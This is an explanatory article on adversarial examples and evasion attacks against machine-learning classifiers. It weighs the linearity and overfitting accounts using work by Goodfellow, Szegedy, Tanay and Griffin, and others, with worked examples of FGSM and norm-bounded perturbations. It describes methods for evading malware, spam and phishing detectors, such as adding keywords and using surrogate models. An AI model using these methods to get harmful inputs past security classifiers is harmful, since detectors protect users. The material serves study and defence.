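# Why linearity and overfitting make machine learning models vulnerable to test-time evasion attacks

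## What evasion attacks are and what needs explaining

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained machine learning model gives a wrong output. The attacker changes only what the model receives at test time, not the model's parameters. For example, a spammer misspells the words that a filter looks for, or a malware author pads a malicious file with content typical of harmless ones. In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts earlier, tampering with the training data or the parameters so that the finished model is already faulty. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also distinguishes the two by whether the attack happens in the training stage or the deployment stage. A backdoor attack requires access to both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to the inputs they want the model to get wrong.

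Most research concerns something narrower, the adversarial example: an input with a small, deliberately chosen perturbation that the model misclassifies although the true class is unchanged. Real attackers often use cruder methods. NIST describes how researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without any optimisation. The small perturbations are the ones that need a theory, because a person looking at the input sees no reason for the model's answer to change.

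### A four-pixel classifier

An invented example illustrates most of the concepts. A classifier assigns a grey image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, to class A or class B. If the classifier is linear, it computes a score, w·x + b, by multiplying each pixel by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant b. Let the weights w be (2, −1, 2, 0), the constant b be −1.7, and the image x be (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9). The score is then 1.2 − 0.2 + 1.0 + 0 − 1.7 = 0.3. The classifier assigns an image to A when the score is positive and to B when it is negative, so it assigns this one to A. The images that score zero form the decision boundary, which is flat for a linear classifier and can curve for other kinds.

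The input gradient is the vector of rates at which the score changes with each pixel. Here it equals w for every image, so raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and changing the fourth pixel has no effect. In a neural network the gradient differs from image to image. Attackers also use the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how badly the output fits the true class, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

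Calling a perturbation small requires a norm, which is a rule for measuring its size. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The max norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel. A perturbation of (−0.06, +0.06, −0.06, 0) measures 0.18 in L1, about 0.10 in L2 and 0.06 in the max norm. It also lowers the example image's score to exactly zero.

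The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, in a stated norm. The cheapest way to the boundary depends on which norm that is:

| Norm of the budget | Cheapest change that reaches the boundary | Distance to the boundary | Largest score change for a budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (−0.15, 0, 0, 0) | 0.15 | 2 |
| L2 | (−0.067, +0.033, −0.067, 0) | 0.10 | 3 |
| Max | (−0.06, +0.06, −0.06, 0) | 0.06 | 5 |

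The last column is the dual norm of the weights. This is the L1 norm of w (2 + 1 + 2 = 5) for a max-norm attack, the L2 norm for an L2 attack, and the largest single weight for an L1 attack. Dividing the score by the dual norm gives the distance to the boundary, which is 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 for the max-norm attack.

The choice of norm affects how an attack looks on real images. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, reports that L2 and max-norm attacks change all the pixels slightly and produce a faint blur, while L1 attacks change a few pixels a lot and leave specks like salt and pepper. None of these norms matches human vision, a limitation that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, acknowledges for the L2 and max norms. The max norm gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to that change in every pixel. A budget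 is therefore a proxy for the condition that matters, which is that the true class stays the same.

The literature commonly uses three error rates. Training error is the share of training examples that the model misclassifies, and test error is the same share on new examples from the same source. Robust error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies when an attacker may perturb each one within the budget. It is never lower than the test error on the same inputs, because the attacker may leave any input unchanged.

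A model overfits when it fits accidental details of its training data, such as a wrong label or a speck that several images happen to share, and so does worse on new examples than on the ones it trained on. Regularisation is any constraint or penalty in training that discourages this. A common form, weight decay, adds to the loss a multiple λ of the sum of the squared weights, so that a weight stays large only if it improves the fit enough to offset the added penalty.

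### The discoveries of 2013

Evasion is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace its study to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. The attacks changed the words with the largest weights first. Many researchers then hoped that non-linear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files built on a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary to leave a wide margin between the classes. They used an RBF kernel, which scores an input by its similarity to training examples and lets the boundary curve. Their most aggressive attack succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the classifier's non-linearity.

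That attack suited linear classifiers, but Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017) built one in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that can be used against any classifier with a differentiable score. It starts from a malicious sample, computes the gradient of the score, and takes a small step that lowers the score. If the change to the sample exceeds the budget, the attack pulls the sample back within it. It repeats these steps until the score stops falling.

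They tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each represented by counts of about 100 keywords. The attack could add up to a set number of keywords but not remove any, because removal tends to corrupt a file. When the detectors were set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, 5 to 10 additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, whatever the strength of its regularisation. Evading the support vector machine with an RBF kernel took more additions.

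Neural networks looked much more robust still, because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack stalled. It succeeded once Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the sample towards known harmless files. The attacker didn't need to see the model, since a surrogate classifier trained on 100 samples worked almost as well.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but with a different aim. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter a classification, expecting the object or its background to change visibly. For an image x and a wrong class l, they sought the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network assigns x + r to l and every pixel of x + r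 stays between 0 and 1. No one can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so they used an approximate gradient-based search. For every image they tried, on every network, the search found a change that people could hardly see. After such changes, a network classified every photograph in one set as an ostrich, though it had classified the originals correctly. Szegedy and colleagues named these altered inputs adversarial examples.

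### Pockets, non-linearity and weak regularisation

Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain how a network can do well on new images when nearly every image has a misclassified near-double. They suggested that the errors lie in low-probability "pockets", which are so rare that a test set almost never contains an image from one, but so densely spread that one lies close to nearly every test image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers among the reals.

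Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that correctly labels irrational numbers as positive or negative but mislabels every rational number. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the test error is zero, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every test case. The pockets idea is therefore coherent, but Tanay and Griffin object that it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

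Extreme non-linearity seemed like a possible explanation, since only a very flexible function can bend its decision boundary finely enough to place an error beside every image. Another result from Szegedy and colleagues was consistent with this. For each layer of AlexNet, a leading image network at the time, they computed an upper bound on the factor by which the layer can amplify a change in its input. The eight bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A large upper bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, as they noted, but a small one would rule them out. They proposed penalising the bounds during training, which is a form of regularisation.

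By the end of 2014 these suspicions had become a common view. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described this view before arguing against it. People blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little model averaging and too little regularisation. Little more than a year earlier, people had seen non-linearity as a protection. Szegedy and colleagues had been cautious about blaming overfitting. Because the same examples also fooled networks trained on other data, they thought the examples were "not just the results of overfitting" to one model or one training set.

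### What an explanation has to cover

Any account of the phenomenon has to fit five findings.

- Small perturbations suffice. Against AlexNet the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. (Distortion here is the root mean square change per pixel.)
- Random noise of the same size mostly does nothing. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations of about 0.06 that made two networks misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise of 0.1 caused no errors at all. Even noise of 1.0, which left the digits hardly readable, spoiled only about half the classifications. The contrast persists in newer work: in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), very small targeted perturbations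 sharply shifted the responses of standard vision models, and random noise had minimal effect.
- Accurate models are vulnerable. Those two MNIST networks had test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%. Tanay and Griffin call this a paradox, since the classes seem to be well separated and yet to meet everywhere.
- The errors are often confident. A classifier's confidence is the probability it attaches to its chosen class. With a max-norm budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues drove one network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. For a simple linear classifier the average was 79.3%.
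- Attacks transfer: an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images and tried the first network's adversarial examples on the second. At their original size they caused 5.9% errors, not far above the 2.4% for random noise. Enlarged to 0.1 they caused 43%, against 2.7% for noise.

The same experiments included three linear classifiers with increasing weight decay. The average distortion needed to fool them rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14, while their test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%. Their vulnerability is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on non-linearity, because a flat boundary has no folds that could contain pockets. The increase in distortion also gives some support to the suspicion about regularisation, although accuracy fell sharply.

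### Two accounts and three kinds of cause

In the linear account, Goodfellow and colleagues argue that models are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to inputs with many dimensions. Many tiny changes to the input, each shifting the score in the attacker's favor, then add up to a large change in the score.

In the overfitting account, models are vulnerable because insufficient regularisation lets them fit chance patterns in the training data. In Tanay and Griffin's version, the decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data vary little, which brings it close to the data with little or no loss of accuracy.

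The linearity and overfitting explanations both remain in use. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists both among the causes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the fundamental mechanism.

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause produces adversarial examples wherever it is present. A necessary cause is present wherever they occur. A contributory cause makes them more common or easier to find, but may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient. Tanay and Griffin deny this.

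Even if a mechanism is sufficient to cause vulnerability in one setting, we may learn little about its role in another. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed in synthetic settings that superposition, the packing of more concepts into a network than it has dimensions, is enough to create vulnerability. How much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of an ordinary image classifier has to be measured separately, and they present their mechanism as a complement to other explanations.

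The same distinctions determine what counts as evidence about linearity and overfitting. A single linear classifier with many inputs and no adversarial examples would refute the claim that linearity is sufficient, but linearity could still contribute in other cases. A network that did not overfit but still misclassified inputs after tiny perturbations would show that overfitting is not necessary. It would not show how much overfitting increases vulnerability.

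## How a linear classifier turns many small changes into one large one

The linear explanation starts from the limited precision of digital inputs. An ordinary image file stores each brightness value in 8 bits and discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. If two images differ by less than that at every pixel, a classifier should put them in the same class. Goodfellow and colleagues showed why a linear classifier with enough inputs might still put them in different classes.

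### The shift in the score

Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation η to an input x. The score becomes

w·(x + η) + b = (w·x + b) + w·η

The part in brackets is the clean score, which the attacker can't change. The attack contributes only w·η, a sum with one term, wᵢηᵢ, for each feature. Under a max-norm budget the attacker can set each ηᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others are, so the sum is largest when every term is as large as possible. That happens when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The perturbation that raises the score most is therefore η = ε·sign(w), and reversing every sign gives the one that lowers it most. Either one moves the score by

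ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where n is the number of features and m is the average size of a weight.

A max-norm budget restricts each feature separately, so it doesn't get tighter as n grows. If m and ε stay the same, doubling the number of features doubles the shift. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. The score depends only on the component of the input that lines up with the weights, so a faint pattern with the right signs can outweigh a much stronger picture. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same formula to a neural network, replacing w with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

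### Other norms and the exact condition for success

For other budgets, the limit comes from Hölder's inequality, |w·η| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖η‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The shift is therefore at most ε times the dual norm ‖w‖_q. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) gives the perturbation that reaches this limit, in which each ηᵢ has the sign of wᵢ and a size proportional to |wᵢ|^(q/p). For an L2 budget the power is 1, so the best perturbation is a scaled copy of the weights, as in the four-pixel example.

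To state when an attack succeeds, let y be 1 if the true class is A and −1 if it is B, so that y(w·x + b) is positive whenever the classifier is right. An attack within the budget can then change a correct answer exactly when

y(w·x + b) < ε × (dual norm of w)

If the two sides are equal, the attack reaches the decision boundary but doesn't cross it. The condition assumes that every feature can change as the attack requires. A pixel that is already fully black can't get darker, so limits on pixel values can keep an input correctly classified even when the formula predicts misclassification.

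Because of this condition, a linear classifier's robust error can be computed without searching for attacks, as the share of inputs whose y(w·x + b) falls below a single known number. Ribeiro and Schön derived the equivalent for regression, where the model predicts a quantity instead of a class. In regression, the attacker can always increase the absolute error by ε times the dual norm of the weights.

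### An example with 784 pixels

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every weight in a linear classifier is either 0.05 or −0.05, the L1 norm of the weights is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2. With a max-norm budget of 0.1, the attacker can shift the score by up to 0.1 × 39.2 = 3.92. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, converts a score s into a probability of class A with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For an image with a clean score of 2, the results are as follows.

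| Change to each pixel | Shift in score | New score | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 up or down at random | typically about 0.14 either way | about 1.86 to 2.14 | about 0.87 to 0.89 |
| 0.1 against the sign of the weight | −3.92 | −1.92 | 0.13 |

The attacker doesn't even need the whole budget, since the boundary is only 2/39.2 = 0.051 away.

Random noise changes every pixel by as much as the attack, but its effects mostly cancel. Each pixel moves the score by 0.005, up about half the time and down the other half. The standard deviation of a sum of n such independent terms grows with √n, so here it is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The attack gives all 784 terms the same sign, so their sum grows with n and is √n = 28 times the noise's standard deviation. Noise would have to move the score by more than 14 standard deviations to change the answer.

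Random changes of ±ε produce a shift in the score with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂, while the attack shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ranges from 1, when only one feature has any weight, to √n, when all the weights are the same size. It is usually near √n if a model spreads its weight over many features. In Ribeiro and Schön's simulations with random inputs, it was about 0.8√n. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, √n is 388.

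This explains why networks that tolerate heavy noise can fail after a tiny targeted change, if they behave roughly linearly over that distance. It doesn't by itself explain why the targeted change can be so tiny, because that also depends on the size of the clean score.

### Handwritten 3s and 7s

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a logistic regression model trained to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its test error rose from 1.6% to 99% when the sign attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25. No other attack under that limit is stronger against a linear classifier, so the 99% error means that almost every image lay within a max-norm distance of 0.25 from the decision boundary.

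A change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is much larger than a change in the last bit. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly binary, recording ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. Tanay and Griffin objected that the perturbation is plainly visible and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. The changes that fool large image networks, by contrast, are invisible and look like noise.

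The test also used only one image size. It shows that a linear classifier with 784 inputs can be very vulnerable, but not that the number of inputs was the reason.

### Tanay and Griffin's objection

The shift εmn grows in proportion to the number of inputs n, but Tanay and Griffin noticed that the clean score w·x is also a sum of n terms. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as the image grows, the clean score grows in proportion to n too, and the ratio of the shift to the score stays the same. For the classifier with weights of 0.05, changing each input by a single 8-bit step would shift the score by 0.15 with 784 inputs and by 29.5 with 150,528, but a clean score of 2 would also grow to 384.

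They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation and added random noise of up to ±0.05 to every pixel in both the original and enlarged images. A linear support vector machine had an error of 2.7% at either size. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel, found by dividing the perturbation by the square root of the number of pixels, was about 0.16 at both sizes, and the attack looked no fainter on the large digits.

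This is good evidence against the claim that more inputs always make a model more vulnerable. However, interpolated pixels carry almost no new information, so the experiment tests only one way a problem can gain dimensions.

### When the number of features matters

Multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten multiplies both the clean score and the shift by ten, but leaves the boundary where it was. As n grows, the classifier therefore becomes easier to evade only if the max-norm distance from x to the boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁, shrinks, and growth in the shift εmn does not by itself show that it does.

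Suppose that every feature equals yμ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ, and that the classifier gives each feature the weight m. The clean score is then a signal of size mnμ plus noise of typical size mσ√n. If each feature is informative enough for the signal to dominate, the score and the attack's shift both grow in proportion to n, and the distance to the boundary settles near μ. Copying existing features has the same result, because it multiplies the score and the shift by the same factor.

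The distance shrinks when the features are individually so weak that μ is no larger than about σ/√n. The clean score is then of order √n while the attack still grows like n. This can't go on indefinitely if μ is constant, because the signal eventually overtakes the noise. It persists only if the features get weaker as they become more numerous. For example, let σ be 1 and μ be 2/√n:

| Independent features | Signal per feature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a max-norm attack of 0.04 |
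|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 97.7% | 94.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Both classifiers have the same total evidence and the same clean accuracy. The second spreads that evidence over so many features that changing each one by 0.04, much less than the noise in any single feature, reverses the total.

A change of units can look like this effect. Ribeiro and Schön studied an example, adapted from Tsipras and colleagues, in which each of n features is the quantity to predict divided by √n, plus noise of the same size. The best linear model gives every feature a weight of 1/√n. Its squared error on clean inputs is 1/n, which approaches zero as features are added. But ‖w‖₁ is √n, so if the max-norm budget stays fixed while the features shrink, the squared error under attack grows at least in proportion to n. With 10,000 features and a budget of 0.1, the squared error rises from 0.0001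 to at least 100.

This is weaker evidence for the linear account than it seems, because the features shrink as their number grows while the attacker's allowance per feature stays the same. The example holds the L2 length of the whole input constant, so at n = 10,000 a typical feature is about 0.014, and the attacker may change it by seven times its own size. Ribeiro and Schön found the same mismatch in the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. They also simulated a related model, in which the features are noisy readings of 20 hidden variables. The error under max-norm attack grew steadily with the number of features when they scaled the inputs to keep the L2 length constant, but hardly changed when they kept the largest feature at a constant size.

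The mismatch can also arise in a textbook version of the argument. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) show that a max-norm change of 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁ is enough to reverse the sign of the score w·x. For randomly oriented weights and large n, this change is very small compared with the L2 length of x. They add that the change itself is small only if x has a moderate L2 length. But pixels don't get dimmer when an image has more of them, so the L2 length of an image grows like √n and cancels the advantage.

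So for linear classifiers, the mathematics supports Goodfellow and colleagues when many features each contribute a little evidence, and Tanay and Griffin when extra features repeat what the others already contain. It doesn't show which case a real dataset resembles, or which weights training will produce.

### What training does with extra pixels

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) kept the idea that vulnerability comes from the classifier's gradients but corrected how fast it grows with the number of inputs, n. Goodfellow and colleagues had treated the average weight m as constant. In practice, engineers start training from random weights with a variance of about 1/n, so that a neuron's output stays the same size however many inputs it has. A typical weight is then about 1/√n, and the shift is ε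 × n × 1/√n = ε√n. Going from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels would multiply the shift by about 7 instead of 51.

Random weights give the √n case again. They have no systematic relation to the image, so the terms of the clean score largely cancel, while the attacker chooses pixel changes whose effects on the score all add up. The result doesn't depend on the norm, as long as the budget allows the same typical change per pixel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that it extends to many kinds of deep network at the start of training, almost regardless of how their layers are arranged.

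Training changes the weights, so they tested whether the pattern still holds in trained networks. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and enlarged the images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. At each size, they trained networks with very similar structures and equal numbers of parameters. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size. The L1 norm of the input gradient, which corresponds to ‖w‖₁ in a linear classifier, grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability rose with it. Their attack changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of the brightness range, about a fifth of one 8-bit step.

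They also used adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs perturbed to fool its current version. As they made this training stronger, the dependence on image size weakened and finally disappeared, though by then accuracy had begun to fall.

Copying pixels made these networks more vulnerable but had no such effect on Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, probably because copying leaves the weights underdetermined. If one pixel becomes four identical ones, the score on any clean image depends only on the sum of their four weights, so the weights (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.45, −0.35, 0.25, −0.15) give the same score. Their L1 norms are 0.2 and 1.2, so an attacker who can change the copies separately can shift the score six times as far with the second set. A support vector machine penalises large weights, so training it leads to the even set. Plain gradient training of a linear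 model moves all four weights by the same amount at each step, so any random initial differences between them remain. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw signs of something similar in their networks, whose gradients away from the training images seemed to drift back towards their initial behaviour.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) reached a compatible result in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* by studying the limit on any classifier's robustness. They enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies. Ordinary training produced classifiers that were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but Shafahi and colleagues proved that the limit itself scales with image width. If perturbations of L2 length up to ε are enough to defeat every classifier on the original images, the corresponding length on the enlarged ones is bε. This is because a classifier can first average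 each block, which shrinks any perturbation's L2 length by a factor of at least b, so the attacker has to start with a perturbation b times as large. When classifiers were adversarially trained on digits 28, 56 and 112 pixels wide, the perturbation they could tolerate doubled with each doubling of width, as predicted. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attributed the extra vulnerability under ordinary training to the training process.

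Shafahi and colleagues also compared two problems with nearly equal numbers of inputs, MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 inputs) and CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072). The photograph classifiers were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The number of inputs can't explain that difference, which they attributed to the greater complexity of the photographs.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank real high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which is less artificial than enlarging images by copying pixels. Their three datasets contained images of vegetable seeds, images of 30 kinds of food, and pictures from ten image generators, where the task was to identify the generator. They trained 192 networks, covering four architectures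 with and without defences, and measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

Larger images needed smaller changes on all three datasets. Between 64 and 400 pixels on a side, the mean squared change required for the most robust network at each size fell about 6-fold on food and more than 20-fold on generated pictures. The √n rule predicts a 39-fold fall, since squaring the change turns √n into n. For ResNet-50, an undefended network, the fall was 8-fold on food and about 130-fold on generated pictures, so no single power of n describes the results. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the fall was steeper on generated pictures because the effect is stronger where a classifier has to rely on weak cues, which the thin-evidence calculation would also predict.

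Shrinking a photograph removes real detail as well as pixels, so this design can't separate the effect of the number of inputs from the effect of their content. One of the models resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels first, so its network always had the same number of inputs, but the required change still fell more than 6-fold on food images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

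## Why neural networks can be attacked as if they were linear

The formulas for linear classifiers are exact only when the score is a linear function of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues extended them to neural networks by arguing that these non-linear networks behave almost linearly over the short distance an attack covers. As evidence, they cited how engineers build networks and how easily an attack designed for linear models defeats them. Mathematicians have since proved a version of the claim for networks with random weights.

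### Networks made of linear pieces

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function, the activation, to that sum. A common activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so each ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input.

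Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, write such a network in a form that makes the linearity visible. For an input x, they take each layer's matrix of weights and replace with zeros the weights that read from neurons that are off. If W₁ˣ to Wₜˣ are the resulting matrices, the score is

Wₜˣ ⋯ W₂ˣ W₁ˣ x

The product of the matrices is a single row of weights, which is also the input gradient. The network is exactly a linear classifier with those weights until the input changes enough to switch a neuron on or off. Each pattern of on and off neurons has its own weights, so the score is piecewise linear.

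An invented network has two inputs and three hidden neurons, whose sums are x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. The score is the first neuron's output, minus twice the second's, plus three times the third's. At the input (0.6, 0.2) the sums are 1, 1 and −0.4, so the third neuron is off and the score is (x₁ + 2x₂) − 2(2x₁ − x₂) = −3x₁ + 4x₂, which equals −1. The sign attack lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by ε. This adds 7ε to the score, which reaches the decision boundary at 0 when ε = 1/7, or about 0.14. At ε = 0.2 the third neuron switches on and the weights become −6 and 7. For ε = 0.3 the linear formula therefore gives a score of 1.1, but the true score is 1.7.

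The switch helped the attacker here, but a different third neuron could have cancelled the gain, so piecewise linearity alone doesn't establish the linear account. A large network has an enormous number of facets, and with enough of them it can approximate any continuous function, however sharply that function bends. The linear account therefore depends on how much the weights change from facet to facet over the length of an attack.

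Goodfellow and colleagues expected little change because engineers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. Their examples were ReLUs, LSTMs (networks for sequences) and maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. Engineers also set up networks with the older, S-shaped sigmoid activation, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), so that most sums stay near the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight. At t = 1, for example, the sigmoid is 0.73 and the tangent to its centre reaches 0.75. Engineers avoid the flat ends because training sends an error signal backwards through the layers and multiplies it by the slope of the curve at each neuron. The slope is 0.25 at t = 0 but only 0.007 at t = 5, so neurons on the flat ends hardly learn.

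### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is close to linear around an input, an attacker can replace it with its linear approximation and use the formula for linear classifiers. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with parameters θ on an input x with true class y. For a small perturbation η,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The last term has the same form as w·η, so the best perturbation under a max-norm budget is the one for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of w:

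η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and under the linear approximation it raises the loss by ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁. Under an L2 budget, the same reasoning gives a step of length ε along the gradient.

For logistic regression, FGSM reduces to the exact attack on a linear classifier. With y = ±1 and a score s, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ), and its gradient with respect to the input is −y(1 − p)w, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true class. Since 1 − p is positive, it doesn't affect the sign, and the perturbation is −εy·sign(w). The FGSM step is therefore the same size even when the model is confident and the loss gradient is very small.

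The attack takes little compute because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also computes the input gradient in a single backward pass. The earlier search by Szegedy and colleagues needed many steps for each image.

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM raised the error rate of softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for several classes, to 99.9%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the digits at the same ε. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the CIFAR-10 pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the attack changed each value by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also changed the answer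 of GoogLeNet, a large image network, on a photograph using an ε of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

Two further experiments tested rival explanations for adversarial examples. FGSM gave an ensemble of twelve maxout networks an error rate of 91.1%, although averaging many networks should remove adversarial examples if they came from the quirks of individual networks. A generative model misclassified 97.5% of the altered digits, which is evidence against the idea that training a model to capture what real digits look like makes it harder to fool.

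Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple attack as evidence that networks are too linear. The evidence is indirect, because success shows only that the gradient at the original image still points in a harmful direction some distance away, which can also be true of a function that curves. Failure would be just as hard to interpret, because networks trained to resist one-step attacks can still fall to attacks that take several smaller steps, as Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) point out in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*.

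### Errors in broad regions

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this linearity more directly by taking an MNIST image of a 4, computing the FGSM direction for a maxout network, and recording the scores of all ten digits as they varied ε from negative to positive values. Each score was clearly piecewise linear in ε. The network classified the image correctly only when ε was close to zero, and its wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of ε.

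This is strong evidence against the idea that errors lie in fine pockets, because the model's answer should then switch repeatedly between right and wrong along the line. In the linear account, an attacker needs only a direction with a positive dot product with the loss gradient and a large enough step. For example, a direction at 60° to the gradient works with an L2 step twice as long as one along the gradient. The error regions would therefore be broad, which would also make an example made for one model more likely to fool another. The published sweep followed only one image and one direction, so it does not show how wide the regions are in other directions.

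Linear scores should also become more extreme as inputs move away from the training data. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Some of these errors came from the softmax output, which forces the ten probabilities to add up to 1. With ten independent outputs, the error rate fell to 68%. Softmax regression, which is linear apart from its output, had an error rate of 59.8%.

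### Radial basis function networks

The same noise images caused no errors in a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF unit compares the input with a stored template μ, and its output falls with distance from the template. In its simplest form, the output is exp(−β‖x − μ‖²), where β sets how quickly it falls. If the output is 0.6 at some distance, it is 0.13 at twice that distance and 0.01 at three times. A linear unit's output, in contrast, grows without limit as the input moves in one direction.

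A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on clean test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore called RBF networks naturally immune, in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled.

The word "immune" overstates this resistance. The network's robust error was still above 50%, and its low confidence helps only if the surrounding system rejects uncertain answers. FGSM is also a poor test of this network because it relies on a linear approximation, which is inaccurate for a function this curved. An attack with several steps might do more damage.

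RBF units also generalise poorly. Shifting a handwritten digit a few pixels doesn't change which digit it is, but it can take the image far from the template. Goodfellow and colleagues described the choice between linear and RBF units as a trade-off. A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, including unfamiliar inputs it should ignore, while an RBF unit responds only near one point and misses many inputs it should recognise. They tried to get the benefits of both by building deeper networks with RBF and other quadratic units, but every version curved enough to resist attack had a high error on its training data.

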